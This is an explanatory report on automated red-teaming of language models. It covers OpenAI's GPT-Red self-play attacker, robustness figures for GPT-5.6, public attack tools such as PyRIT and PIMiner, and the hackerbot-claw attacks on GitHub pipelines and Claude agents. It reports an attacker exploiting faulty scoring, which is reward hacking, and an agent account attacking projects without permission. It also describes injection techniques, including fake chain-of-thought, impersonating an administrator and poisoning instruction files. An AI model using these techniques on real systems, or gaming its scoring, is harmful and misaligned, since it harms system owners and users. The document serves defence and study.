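In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model it had trained to attack other language models. The attackers in PAIR, TAP and the 2026 jailbreak experiment were general-purpose models instructed to attack. GPT-Red learned from the results of its own attacks, mostly prompt injections, on other models while they were learning to resist. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released the same month.

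Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red because they had too few attacks to train models on. Developers often make a model more robust through adversarial training, showing it attacks and rewarding it for resisting them. But collections of attacks from human testers are small, and a model can learn to resist those attacks while remaining vulnerable to others. Two earlier defences, StruQ and SecAlign, used even less varied attacks. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), they trained models on planted instructions that people had designed by hand or filled in from templates.

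OpenAI had trained attackers before GPT-Red. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts are scored and it shifts towards those that score well, to both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. Injection was harder because attackers' goals vary too much for a single judge to cover. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described similar automated testing of OpenAI's browser agent. GPT-Red is much larger. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power to train the attacker as it had used for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model.

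### What GPT-Red can change and see

In the indirect attacks, GPT-Red is allowed to edit one tool response, or a few unprivileged files, that the target will read during its task. If the shop's assistant reads a supplier's email, GPT-Red can rewrite the body of that email, but it can't change the owner's instructions or the way the email tool works. In coding tasks, it can't edit AGENTS.md, a file where users keep standing instructions for their agents.

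GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text of whatever it is about to alter. It can also query the target a limited number of times. After a query, it sometimes receives a record of everything the target did, and often the log-likelihoods, which show how probable each piece of text was according to the target. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, though the term normally covers only input and output.

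OpenAI gives GPT-Red a goal for each task, such as sending simulated private data to an outside address, running an untrusted program or deleting a directory. Some tasks also limit the length of the attack or require it to match the format of a normal tool response.

To get enough variety, OpenAI adapted the tasks it already used to train its models' ordinary abilities. The target might be browsing the web, reading email or a calendar, calling a developer's functions or working on code. The harness interrupts it so that GPT-Red can make its edit. In some tasks the attack has to be an image. In one published example, GPT-Red drew a coffee shop receipt containing a fraudulent web address. OpenAI also included direct injections and jailbreaks, but GPT-Red got less training on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn conversations.

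### Testing drafts before submitting one

GPT-Red works in a harness with two main tools. One is a terminal, where it can write files and run programs. The other sends a draft attack to the target and returns the result. GPT-Red can revise the draft and try again until it settles on a version or runs out of time, and then it submits one final attack.

Because it can write programs, GPT-Red can also test many drafts at once. In one published example, it wrote a script that sent five wordings to the target five times each. Four fooled the target every time and the fifth only once, so GPT-Red submitted one of those four. In another case, to extract a secret PIN, it divided the possible numbers into groups and used its queries to rule groups out.

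### One round of self-play

OpenAI trained the attacker by self-play, which means that the attacker and its targets improve by competing with each other. One round has seven steps:

1. The training software picks a task, the files that go with it, and a target model. Suppose that the task is to reorder stock after reading the supplier's emails.
2. It picks the place for the attack, here the body of one email, and a goal, such as getting the assistant to send out a password. It gives GPT-Red the goal and the permitted information.
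3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the target and submits a final attack. The software discards the test runs.
4. Programs and model judges check that the attack is valid. If GPT-Red broke the rules, for instance by altering more than the email, it gets a reward of 0.
5. The software inserts the final attack into the email and lets the target continue from there.
6. It calculates two rewards. GPT-Red earns its reward if the assistant sends out the password, and the target earns its reward for ignoring the attack and finishing the stock order.
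7. It updates both models, making whatever earned a high reward more likely next time.

The attacker and the target can both miss their rewards. If the assistant keeps the password safe but abandons the order, the attack has failed, but the target hasn't done its job either. Without a reward for completing the task, a target could learn to resist attacks by refusing to read email at all. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the same problem in a much smaller self-play system for jailbreaks. Its target scored −1 for a harmful answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for an answer that was both safe and helpful.

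The validity check in step 4 enforces the limits on the attacker, but the scoring can still be wrong. In one direct injection task, the target had instructions never to use symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring code counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues write that their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguities. An attacker trained with faulty scoring learns to exploit the faults, so some of its recorded successes will not be real.

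In trials with a smaller target, the attacker's success rate fell during training when the target learned to resist one kind of attack, then recovered when the attacker found another. Wallace and colleagues also trained targets against an attacker that did not learn, both with and without letting it test drafts. The target trained by self-play improved fastest and became the most robust. This is the best evidence in the paper that self-play itself helps, because the other conditions were similar.

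Early in training, the attacker used simple attacks, such as telling the target to disregard earlier instructions. Later it began using a "fake chain of thought", text that imitates a model's own reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's instruction as its own conclusion.

Other people were also using this kind of attack, which OpenAI presented as new. After MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) appeared, a second team told the magazine that it had found a very similar attack in a contest OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintained that GPT-Red had found its version first, but updated its paper to acknowledge the other work. Dziemian and colleagues also found the technique in 13,878 attacks from their public contest, where it had the highest success rate of 27 strategies, at 4.3%. GPT-Red may well have discovered the attack independently, but that discovery is poor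 evidence that the model finds attacks people would miss.

### Why OpenAI used several targets

In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, a problem researchers call mode collapse. This matters because a model that trains on only one kind of attack learns to resist only that kind.

When several targets are robust in different ways, no single attack works on all of them, so the attacker earns more reward by probing each one for its particular weakness. To test this, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed targets, then tried the attacks it had found for one target on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had been tailoring its attacks to each target.

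Training only the attacker was less effective than training both models through self-play. The attacker got good at breaking the target it trained against but did worse on unfamiliar ones, and its attacks were more likely to become repetitive. Later versions of the self-play attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the target.

Tan and colleagues also used several targets, and deducted points when a new attack resembled earlier successful ones. The success rate of their largest attacker against Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 21.84% to 67.75%. Self-play therefore works at a scale universities can afford, although against much weaker targets than OpenAI's.

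The targets also need to be of suitable difficulty. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, explain why for a common form of reinforcement learning in which the attacker writes a group of *K* attacks for the same test case and learns by comparing them. If all of them fail, there is nothing to compare, and the same is true if all of them succeed. When each attack succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that a group contains at least one success and one failure is

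1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*.

An attacker that succeeds once in a thousand tries learns something from only 0.8% of groups of eight tries. The share rises to 57% at a success rate of 10%, and to 99% at 50%. A weak attacker paired with a very robust target therefore learns almost nothing. OpenAI avoided this by starting from a strong model and using a range of its past models, up to GPT-5.5, as targets. Self-play also helps, since a target that begins weak gives the attacker some early successes and becomes harder to beat as the attacker improves.

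### The comparison with human attackers

OpenAI's most prominent result comes from a replica of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. OpenAI kept the scenarios but replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by its own models, and the target was GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper by Wallace and colleagues.

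The 13% is probably an average over individual human attacks. That would fit the paper's description of the measure as an average attack success rate, and its finding that humans do about as well as GPT-5.5 when GPT-5.5 writes a single attack without testing it. The 13% can't be the share of scenarios in which at least one person broke GPT-5.1 in the original contest, because that share must have been at least 35.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest share of any model, and people broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

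If so, OpenAI compared a typical human attack with the result of GPT-Red's whole search, and the comparison is as uneven as the jailbreak one in the first section. The contestants also had practice tries, about four for each attack they submitted for judging, but their average includes beginners' attacks. They also mostly faced models with reasoning turned off, including GPT-5.1.

The comparison between the two OpenAI models is cleaner. GPT-5.5 did much better once it could test drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red also had a higher success rate at the same number of queries, so its lead didn't come only from trying more often. Both the harness and the training therefore contributed. Wallace and colleagues warn that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it never generates.

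### Ten attempts to steal data

OpenAI also set GPT-Red against its own coding agent, Codex CLI, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. In each of ten tasks, none of them from its training, GPT-Red had to make the agent leak data. It could choose which task to work on next and, unlike the attackers in the 2026 jailbreak experiment, apply what it had learned on one task to another.

The measure was the number of tasks in which the attacker had found a working injection, plotted against the amount of text it had produced. GPT-5.5, in the same harness, kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red continued to break harder ones. The results support the claim that the training helps on difficult cases, but ten tasks and three runs from scratch per model are too few to give a precise success rate.

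### The vending machine

The test closest to a real attack took place in OpenAI's office, where an AI agent called Vendy runs a vending machine. Andon Labs, a company that tests how well agents do real jobs, built Vendy. The agent talks to customers on Slack, keeps track of stock, changes prices and orders products.

OpenAI gave GPT-Red three objectives: cut the price of an expensive item in stock to $0.50, the lowest price Vendy could set; get Vendy to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50; and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red first practiced on a simulated copy of Vendy, where it could see which tools the agent used in response to each message. After testing many messages, it found one with fabricated details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three objectives.

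As in the $30 mug example, where a customer claims the owner's authority, Vendy could change prices but could not reliably tell who was entitled to ask. The result also shows that an attack developed on a copy can work on the real system. This one did even though GPT-Red had incomplete knowledge of the model and harness behind Vendy. A later section covers how an attacker would get a copy without help.

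People supplied most of what came before the search:

- the choice of Vendy as the target, and permission to attack it
- the three objectives
- a description of how the system worked
- a simulation that closely matched it and showed the agent's tool calls
- a way to send messages to the live agent.

GPT-Red found the attack and used it. OpenAI later disclosed the flaws and said in its announcement that new safeguards were being tested. Judged by the five decisions, this was an automated search with some action on success, because the attacker went from rehearsal to a live attack. It did not choose its target or gain access on its own. One success on one machine does not show how often such attacks would work elsewhere, and OpenAI gives no success rate for the live system.

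### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

Once GPT-Red was ready, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The company measured how often each attack in a set worked on a target, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one set of tasks from each general area and left agentic coding out of this training entirely.

The percentages OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 count different things.

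| Figure | Attacks | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4% | New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest scenarios | Attempts that succeeded |
| Over 50%, up to 89% | The strongest attacks, and unfamiliar tasks and areas | Attacks the model resisted |
| 100% | Old human attacks from the contest | Attacks the model resisted, after a person corrected one judging error |
| 0.05% | GPT-Red's direct injections | Attacks that succeeded |
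| 95.9% | Direct injections with a fake chain of thought | Attacks the model resisted |

The drop in attack success from 84% against GPT-5.1 to below 4% against GPT-5.6 may not be a twentyfold improvement, because OpenAI describes the first figure as a share of scenarios, while the second is an average over attempts. An attacker that succeeds in nearly 4% of attempts can still succeed in many scenarios by trying repeatedly.

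The range from 50% to 89% is less reassuring, since nearly half the attacks still worked on the worst of these tests. OpenAI chose these attacks and settings to be hard, so the figures do not represent ordinary traffic. They are still a better guide to how GPT-5.6 handles new attacks than the 100%, which came from old human attacks that nobody had adapted to the model. In another comparison, which OpenAI gave MIT Technology Review, some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time against GPT-5 from August 2025 and less than 23% of the time against GPT-5.6.

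It is unclear how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. Resistance to direct injections with a fake chain of thought rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6, but the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI had also been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. To isolate GPT-Red's effect, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained the same way but without GPT-Red's attacks.

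A model can also resist attacks by becoming less useful. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and did not become more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

### How far the results carry over

OpenAI built the attacker, the main targets and most of the tests, and ran the tests itself. Jessica Ji, who works on AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told MIT Technology Review that self-play was a good approach and that the results looked very promising. She was commenting on OpenAI's results and had not repeated the experiment.

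Some features of the tests make attacks look easier than they would be for an outsider. The replica of the contest left out system-level protections, which are the safeguards a company puts around a model, such as filters and limits on its tools. Wallace and colleagues say this inflates the success rates. GPT-Red also saw the assistant's tool calls, the judges' comments and the log-likelihoods, which few outsiders could get. An attacker who emails the shop's assistant might see only a reply, or nothing.

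The below-4% figure could also make GPT-5.6 look safer than it is, because the model was trained on attacks from GPT-Red and then tested against GPT-Red. An attacker with different methods, or one newly trained against GPT-5.6, could succeed more often. GPT-Red is also weaker than people at attacks that need a conversation and at attacks hidden in images, so its low success rates are weak evidence that GPT-5.6 resists those. OpenAI still uses human testers, and sometimes has GPT-Red generate variations on an attack that a person has found.

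### Availability and later work

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use. Yin and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI had not released the model or the details of its training recipe, so nobody outside the company can repeat the main experiments. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of its creators, told MIT Technology Review that training such an attacker was "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do".

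The cost supports him on an exact equivalent, since few organisations can spend as much on an attacker as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement learning of a production model. But others have since built useful attackers at far lower cost. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) broke GPT-5.1 in 61.9% of 21 scenarios from the same contest without training an attacker model. Google also has an automated attack pipeline, which, according to *AutoPI* (2026), rewards new manipulation techniques and was used to test Gemini 4.

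Yin and colleagues ran the closest thing to an outside test of GPT-5.6. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write indirect injections against two members of the GPT-5.6 family, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Two existing training methods produced no successful attacks on either target, because the attacker never had a first success to learn from. The researchers then trained it against progressively harder targets, starting with GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. After this training, it succeeded in 69.6% of attempts against Luna and 18.3% against Terra. At least one of ten attempts worked in 93.8% of test cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

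The steps between targets had to be the right size. An attacker trained without the Luna step broke only 1.6% of cases on Terra within ten attempts. One that started on the older GPT-4o-mini broke 1.4% on Luna, compared with 87.5% for one that started on GPT-5-nano. This fits the formula for learning from groups, since an attacker trained only on an easy target may still fail every time against the next one.

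These figures do not directly contradict OpenAI's below-4% rate. Yin and colleagues used different test cases, a medium reasoning setting, and models other than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement names Sol and gives no separate results for Luna and Terra. A third of the roughly 560 cases also came from the area in which the attacker had trained. In the other two areas, it succeeded in 45.0% and 31.7% of cases against Terra within ten attempts, and in 29.9% on an unrelated benchmark.

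But the results show why a low success rate for existing attackers is limited reassurance. The untrained Qwen model and a standard fixed attack had both failed completely against Luna and Terra on that unrelated benchmark, so anyone who tested only those attackers would have called the models secure. The trained attacker also worked, without further training, on models it had not been trained against. It broke 47.3% of cases on the newer GPT-6-Luna within ten attempts, and 95.4% on a version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Yin and colleagues have published their code.

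## Attack software that anyone can run

OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, but anyone can download other programs that attack AI systems. Some send a set of known attacks and record which ones work. Others run the basic loop, and the newest leave most of the planning to an agent. Developers intend these programs for security teams, and a person still names the target and the goal.

### Four public tools

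Microsoft (2024) released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, so that security professionals and machine learning engineers could look for risks in their own systems. The user names a target and supplies a set of harmful requests, which an attack component turns into messages. Microsoft's documentation lists single-turn attacks, which send one message, and multi-turn attacks such as TAP and Crescendo. Crescendo starts a harmless conversation and escalates it step by step. According to the notes for the Talk Python podcast episode *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, a model trained to attack writes the messages, and a person can edit an attack before it is sent or overrule the score.

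PyRIT's support for attacking agents came later. Microsoft (2025) extended a hosted service built on PyRIT to cover agents as well as models, with more than 20 attack strategies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) examined how well the toolkit handles threats specific to agents, such as tool misuse and false entries planted in an agent's memory.

NVIDIA's garak is a scanner that sends test prompts from dozens of categories and checks the replies with programs called detectors. Promptfoo does similar work from a configuration file in which the user lists the tests. Both descriptions come from *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* by Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), who work for Dreadnode, a security company with a rival system.

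Dreadnode's system is itself an agent. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, including PAIR and TAP. It then writes a program to run the chosen methods, starts it and reports the results. The user can ask for a different attack without repeating the target or the goal, because the agent keeps the session's context.

| Tool | Who picks the target and goal | Adapts to replies | Memory | Attacks agents that use tools |
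|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | The user | Yes, in multi-turn attacks | Stores conversations and results | Yes, through Microsoft's hosted service |
| garak | The user | None described | None described | None described |
| Promptfoo | The user, in a configuration file | None described | None described | None described |
| Dreadnode's agent | The user, in ordinary language | Yes | Within a session | Yes |

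Dheekonda and colleagues describe the two competing tools only briefly, so "none described" does not rule a feature out.

Dheekonda and colleagues demonstrated their agent by having it attack Llama Scout, a 2025 model from Meta, with 68 harmful or discriminatory goals. The agent made 674 attacks in about three hours, and they report a success rate of about 85%. But only 401 of the attacks (59.5%) produced a full jailbreak, and another 20 produced a partial one. Llama Scout refused in the other 253.

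The 85% matches 573 "findings" divided by the number of attacks. An attack counted as a finding if it scored at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 152 findings scored below 0.5. Since only 421 attacks got full or partial compliance, about 152 of the findings were apparently refusals. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged them.

The title's claim of "from weeks to hours" is based on the company's experience, and Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. But the demonstration shows that someone can run several hundred attacks in an afternoon without writing code.

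### Fixed prompts and adaptive attacks

Suppose a scanner sends the shop's assistant 500 known attacks. After each failure, it sends the next prompt on its list, whereas an adaptive attacker would use the assistant's reply to revise its attack. If the developer had trained the assistant to refuse those 500 prompts, the scanner would report a perfect score even if a slightly different message could still get the mug for $1.

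*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it matters to adapt an attack to the defence. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had let through almost no attacks in their designers' own tests, which used fixed collections of old attacks or general attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with methods that learn from results, including training a model by reinforcement learning and a search in which a model kept rewriting the more promising drafts.

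Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them add a reminder of the user's real task to the prompt. Fixed attacks on these succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded over 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ, another training-based defence, failed in every case. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by a model judge don't explain the results.

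Filters that scan text for attacks did little better. The search got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71%. In these tests the attacker could see how confident the filter was that a message was malicious, which an outsider usually can't. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Fixed scans have a similar use. They take few resources to run and can be repeated after an update to check whether it has reopened an old weakness. But a clean scan only means that the prompts it tried failed.

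The attacks in this work were adaptive in two ways. The software revised its messages in response to the target, as in the basic loop, and the researchers studied each defence and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of how it worked, and 95% of the time with one. Public tools automate the first kind of adaptation well. Dreadnode's agent attempts the second by recommending attacks to suit the target, but its choices haven't been compared with those of experts, so nobody knows how good they are.

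People also found attacks that the software missed. On a selected set of cases, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants in an online contest with more than 500 entrants succeeded in all of them. OpenAI found that GPT-Red did far better than people, but its human figure is probably an average over single attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a case as broken if any participant broke it. Both findings can hold, because a large group can break nearly every case even if the typical attempt is weak.

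An attacker learns more from a failed injection if it can see whether the target agent ignored it or carried out part of the attack. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, scored each injection by how far the agent got through the tool calls that the attack required. On simulated tasks in the messaging program Slack, this raised the success rate to 77.1%, from 58.3% for the best other automatic method.

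Zhu and Yang then used the attacks to build a guard that watches the agent's actions, and their attacker's success rate fell to zero. Because the guard had learned from the same attacker, this result is only weak evidence that it would stop an attacker that adapts to it.

### PIMiner's library of strategies

PAIR starts from scratch on every new test case. Wang and colleagues built PIMiner, released in August 2026, to reuse what it learns from earlier cases. It attacks by indirect prompt injection and keeps a library of text files, one per strategy. Each file describes how the strategy works, which targets and tasks it suits, where it has succeeded and where it fails.

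A training run against one target has four steps:

1. A model called the router reads a summary of each strategy and picks up to three for the case. If none fits, the attacker starts from scratch.
2. The attacker writes an injection and sees the result. Before each new try it must explain why the last one failed. It has ten tries.
3. The harness condenses the record of the finished case into notes, which the attacker can read when it works on later cases against the same target.
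4. Once all the cases are finished, another model reviews them and updates the library.

When a success fits an existing strategy, the reviewer adds it to that strategy's file as an example. If the strategy has worked on a new kind of task, the reviewer also broadens the description of where it applies. A success that depends on a new mechanism gets its own file. The reviewer uses failures to narrow a file's claims or add a warning. It must support each change with a specific case, which keeps it from filling the library with guesses.

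Wang and colleagues trained PIMiner on 20 cases each from IPIArena and AgentDojo. IPIArena comes from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, and AgentDojo simulates office, banking and travel tasks. The targets were GPT-5-nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The library began with an empty template and ended with seven strategies.

About 80% of the recorded examples used two of the strategies. One presents the harmful action as a required step in an official procedure, and the other imitates a new message from the user. Wang and colleagues write that the building blocks of all the strategies had already been published. PIMiner's contribution was to work out which strategy works on which target. One strategy, for example, succeeded only against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

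To measure what the memory added, they removed both the library and the notes, which left an attacker much like PAIR. Restoring them raised the average success rate on four unfamiliar targets by almost 20 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and by almost 18 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each kind of memory also helped on its own. The router cut the text the attacker had to read by 43% and 61%, which saved money with little or no loss of success.

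### PIMiner's results and their uncertainty

Wang and colleagues tested PIMiner, with the library frozen, on 21 other cases from IPIArena and 30 from AgentDojo. A case counts as a success if any of up to ten tries worked. The 95% intervals below are not in the paper. They use Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples, and treat the cases as a random sample of similar ones.

| Target | IPIArena, 21 cases | Rough 95% interval | AgentDojo, 30 cases | Rough 95% interval |
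|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 55–89% | 86.7% | 70–95% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 41–79% | 53.3% | 36–70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 24–64% | 40.0% | 25–58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8% | 1–23% | 3.3% | 1–17% |

The 42.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 9 successes in 21 cases, and the true rate on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 64%, so the results don't establish that GPT-5.1 is easier to break than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much lower rates for Claude Opus 4.5 are harder to explain by chance, since PIMiner broke it in only one case from each collection.

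Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were new to PIMiner, so their results support the claim that the library works on unfamiliar targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a training target, so its results measure only how well PIMiner handles new cases on a model it trained against.

Wang and colleagues also compare PIMiner's 28.6% success rate on its first try against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the 1.0% average for human contestants in the original contest. But on that first try PIMiner used a library built partly from the same contest and the same model, so the comparison does not show that it is 28 times as good as a person.

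The benchmarks gave PIMiner the target, the goal and the place for the injection, along with accurate feedback after each try on whether the attack had worked. An outside attacker may not get that feedback.

In the paper's main text, Wang and colleagues put the cost of building the library at about $20, spent on queries to the targets. They also list about $127 for using Claude Opus 4.7 as attacker, router and reviewer, which their subscription covered. The total, about $147, is tiny compared with the cost of training GPT-Red.

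### Models that solve hacking puzzles

PIMiner's harness fixes the order of work for every case. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave models more freedom, in a set of 70 puzzles. In each one, the model had to get a secret string out of a system by exploiting a weakness in the system's AI. The model received the same description and starter code as a human player and had to work out the method of attack itself. It could write and run programs for up to 100 steps. A program checked the string, so the scores didn't depend on a model judge.

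Each model generally got ten runs at each puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 puzzles (61%) at least once and succeeding in 46.9% of its runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39 (56%) and succeeded in 34.3% of runs. Llama 4 Scout, an open model, solved seven and succeeded in 1.0% of runs.

The 61% includes puzzles that involved analysing data or fooling image classifiers, so it is not a success rate for attacks on language models. Only 25 of the puzzles were prompt injections. The leading models averaged 49% on those, and even the best scored below 26% on breaking into the surrounding system. Nearly all the puzzles were public, so some models may have seen solutions during training. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what attackers could do in late 2026.

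### What 214,271 attempts show about automation

The puzzles come from Crucible, a site that Dreadnode runs for human players. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 of its users on 30 puzzles involving language models. It reports a success rate of 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones. Dheekonda and colleagues cite these figures to support red teaming by agents.

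But "automated" meant that a human user's activity looked scripted, not that an AI was attacking. The researchers labelled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. A statistical classifier and two language models sorted the less obvious sessions by features such as timing and content. The scripts could do anything from trying a list of words to revising attacks in response to replies.

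The percentages are shares of pairs of a user and a puzzle, and a pair counted as a success if the user eventually solved the puzzle. Only 1.97% of individual attempts worked. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so automation could have had the higher success rate even if each scripted message was less likely to work than a manual one. More than half of the 347 "automated" pairs also included manual sessions. These mixed pairs succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones.

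The users chose whether to automate, so those who wrote scripts may have been more skilled or more determined. Mulla and colleagues also point out that people had little reason to automate a puzzle they could solve in a few minutes. Successful manual approaches took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. The study is good evidence that persistence helps and that software makes it easier to persist, but it does not test whether an AI attacker would do better than a person with a script.

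### The dispute over release

Nasr and colleagues argue that withholding their methods would be more dangerous than publishing them, because developers would keep relying on defences that only appear to work. Their own results are the best evidence for this. The designers of the 12 defences had tested them, and many would probably have found the weaknesses if strong adaptive attacks had been easy to run. Mulla and colleagues compare the new tools to the scanners that made finding website flaws routine. Wang and colleagues add that successful attacks can be used to train models to resist them. A small company that cannot afford a system like GPT-Red can test its own assistant with a public tool.

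The argument against releasing attack software is that people can also use it on systems they don't have permission to test. Both Nasr and colleagues and Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. The danger grows as the tools get easier to use. Dheekonda and colleagues wanted people without specialist knowledge to be able to test AI systems, but an agent that makes this possible also lets criminals without that knowledge attack them. Their agent requires access to Dreadnode's platform, which could give the company some chance to shut out abusers. Developers don't have that control over a program that runs entirely on the user's own computer.

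In ordinary software security, researchers can often wait for the manufacturer to fix a flaw before they publish it. If David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, publication can leave the owner of a vulnerable agent with little to do except restrict its tools. But partial fixes still help a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted PIMiner in 20 of the 21 IPIArena cases, and developers need a supply of attacks to train a model to resist that well.

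People also disagree about how much a release adds to what attackers already have. Wang and colleagues defend releasing PIMiner partly by arguing that it organises known techniques and doesn't introduce fundamentally new ones. Their own experiment weakens that defence, because organising known techniques evidently helped an attacker a great deal. When they gave PIMiner's finished library to PAIR, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker, PAIR's success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%.

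Secrecy would achieve more for tools that are harder to rebuild. A skilled group could reproduce something like PIMiner for a few hundred dollars and some weeks of work, so keeping the code secret would mostly hold back unskilled attackers. Very few organisations could reproduce GPT-Red, so OpenAI's decision to keep it internal does more to limit who can use such a tool.

The papers do not measure how often criminals use public attack tools or how many weaknesses owners fix because of them, so the argument rests on plausibility. One compromise would be to publish the code and test cases but keep a trained library private until developers had used it to strengthen their models. Wang and colleagues published their code with documentation of its intended use, which does not prevent other uses.

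## Hackerbot-claw and other attacks on deployed AI systems

In late February 2026, hackerbot-claw, an account on the code-sharing site GitHub, attacked at least eight public software projects without their owners' permission. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Most of its attacks were ordinary break-ins to the systems that test and publish software. At two projects, it tried to mislead an AI agent that the owners were using, and both agents refused.

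### Build pipelines and outside contributions

Many software projects use a build pipeline to test, assemble and publish a program after a programmer changes it. A pipeline is a list of commands that a computer runs automatically whenever a certain event occurs. GitHub's version is called GitHub Actions. Some of the commands need passwords or access tokens, for example to publish a new release, and the pipeline supplies them.

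Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by copying the project, editing the copy and opening a pull request, which is a request for the maintainers to adopt the edit. Maintainers want to know whether a change works before they spend time on it, so a stranger's pull request can start the pipeline. Some pipelines also start when somebody types a command in a comment, such as one to tidy the formatting.

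The danger arises when a pipeline handles a stranger's files while it has access to the project's tokens. GitHub's `pull_request_target` setting runs the pipeline with the project's own permissions even when the pull request comes from outside. If the pipeline then runs a program from the stranger's copy of the project, that program gets the same permissions.

A related flaw occurs when the pipeline pastes text that the stranger chose, such as a file name, into one of its commands. The stranger can then write a name that runs as part of the command. As with SQL injection, the lasting fix is to pass the name separately from the command.

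### The attacks on the pipelines

Sharma (2026) published the first detailed account, *hackerbot-claw*, on 1 March for StepSecurity, which sells protection for pipelines. At awesome-go, a popular list of software for the Go programming language, hackerbot-claw altered a script that checks contributions, and made six attempts in 18 hours. The first four failed for technical reasons, the fifth ran, and the sixth also sent the project's access token to an outside server. At the akri project, hackerbot-claw only had to add one line to a script, because anyone could make the pipeline run that script by posting a comment.

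At RustPython and at a Microsoft project, the account hid a command in the name of a branch, a separate line of work within a project. At Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, it hid one in the name of a file. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of Datadog, reports that the first command failed, but a second one 18 minutes later ran and let the attacker add a harmless change on a new branch. Company-wide rules protected the main code, and the pipeline held no critical secrets. Datadog also uses a language model to check every incoming pull request, and the model raised an alarm about half a minute after the attacker's first request arrived.

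### The attempts on Claude agents

The ambient-code project used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review pull requests. The pipeline had the agent read CLAUDE.md, the project's file of standing instructions for Claude Code, before each review. This file has the same purpose as AGENTS.md, which OpenAI did not let GPT-Red edit. Here the attacker could edit the instructions, because the pipeline loaded the pull request's copy of the file. The maintainers had also let any GitHub user start a review that ran with write access to the project, although Anthropic's documentation warns against opening the tool to everyone.

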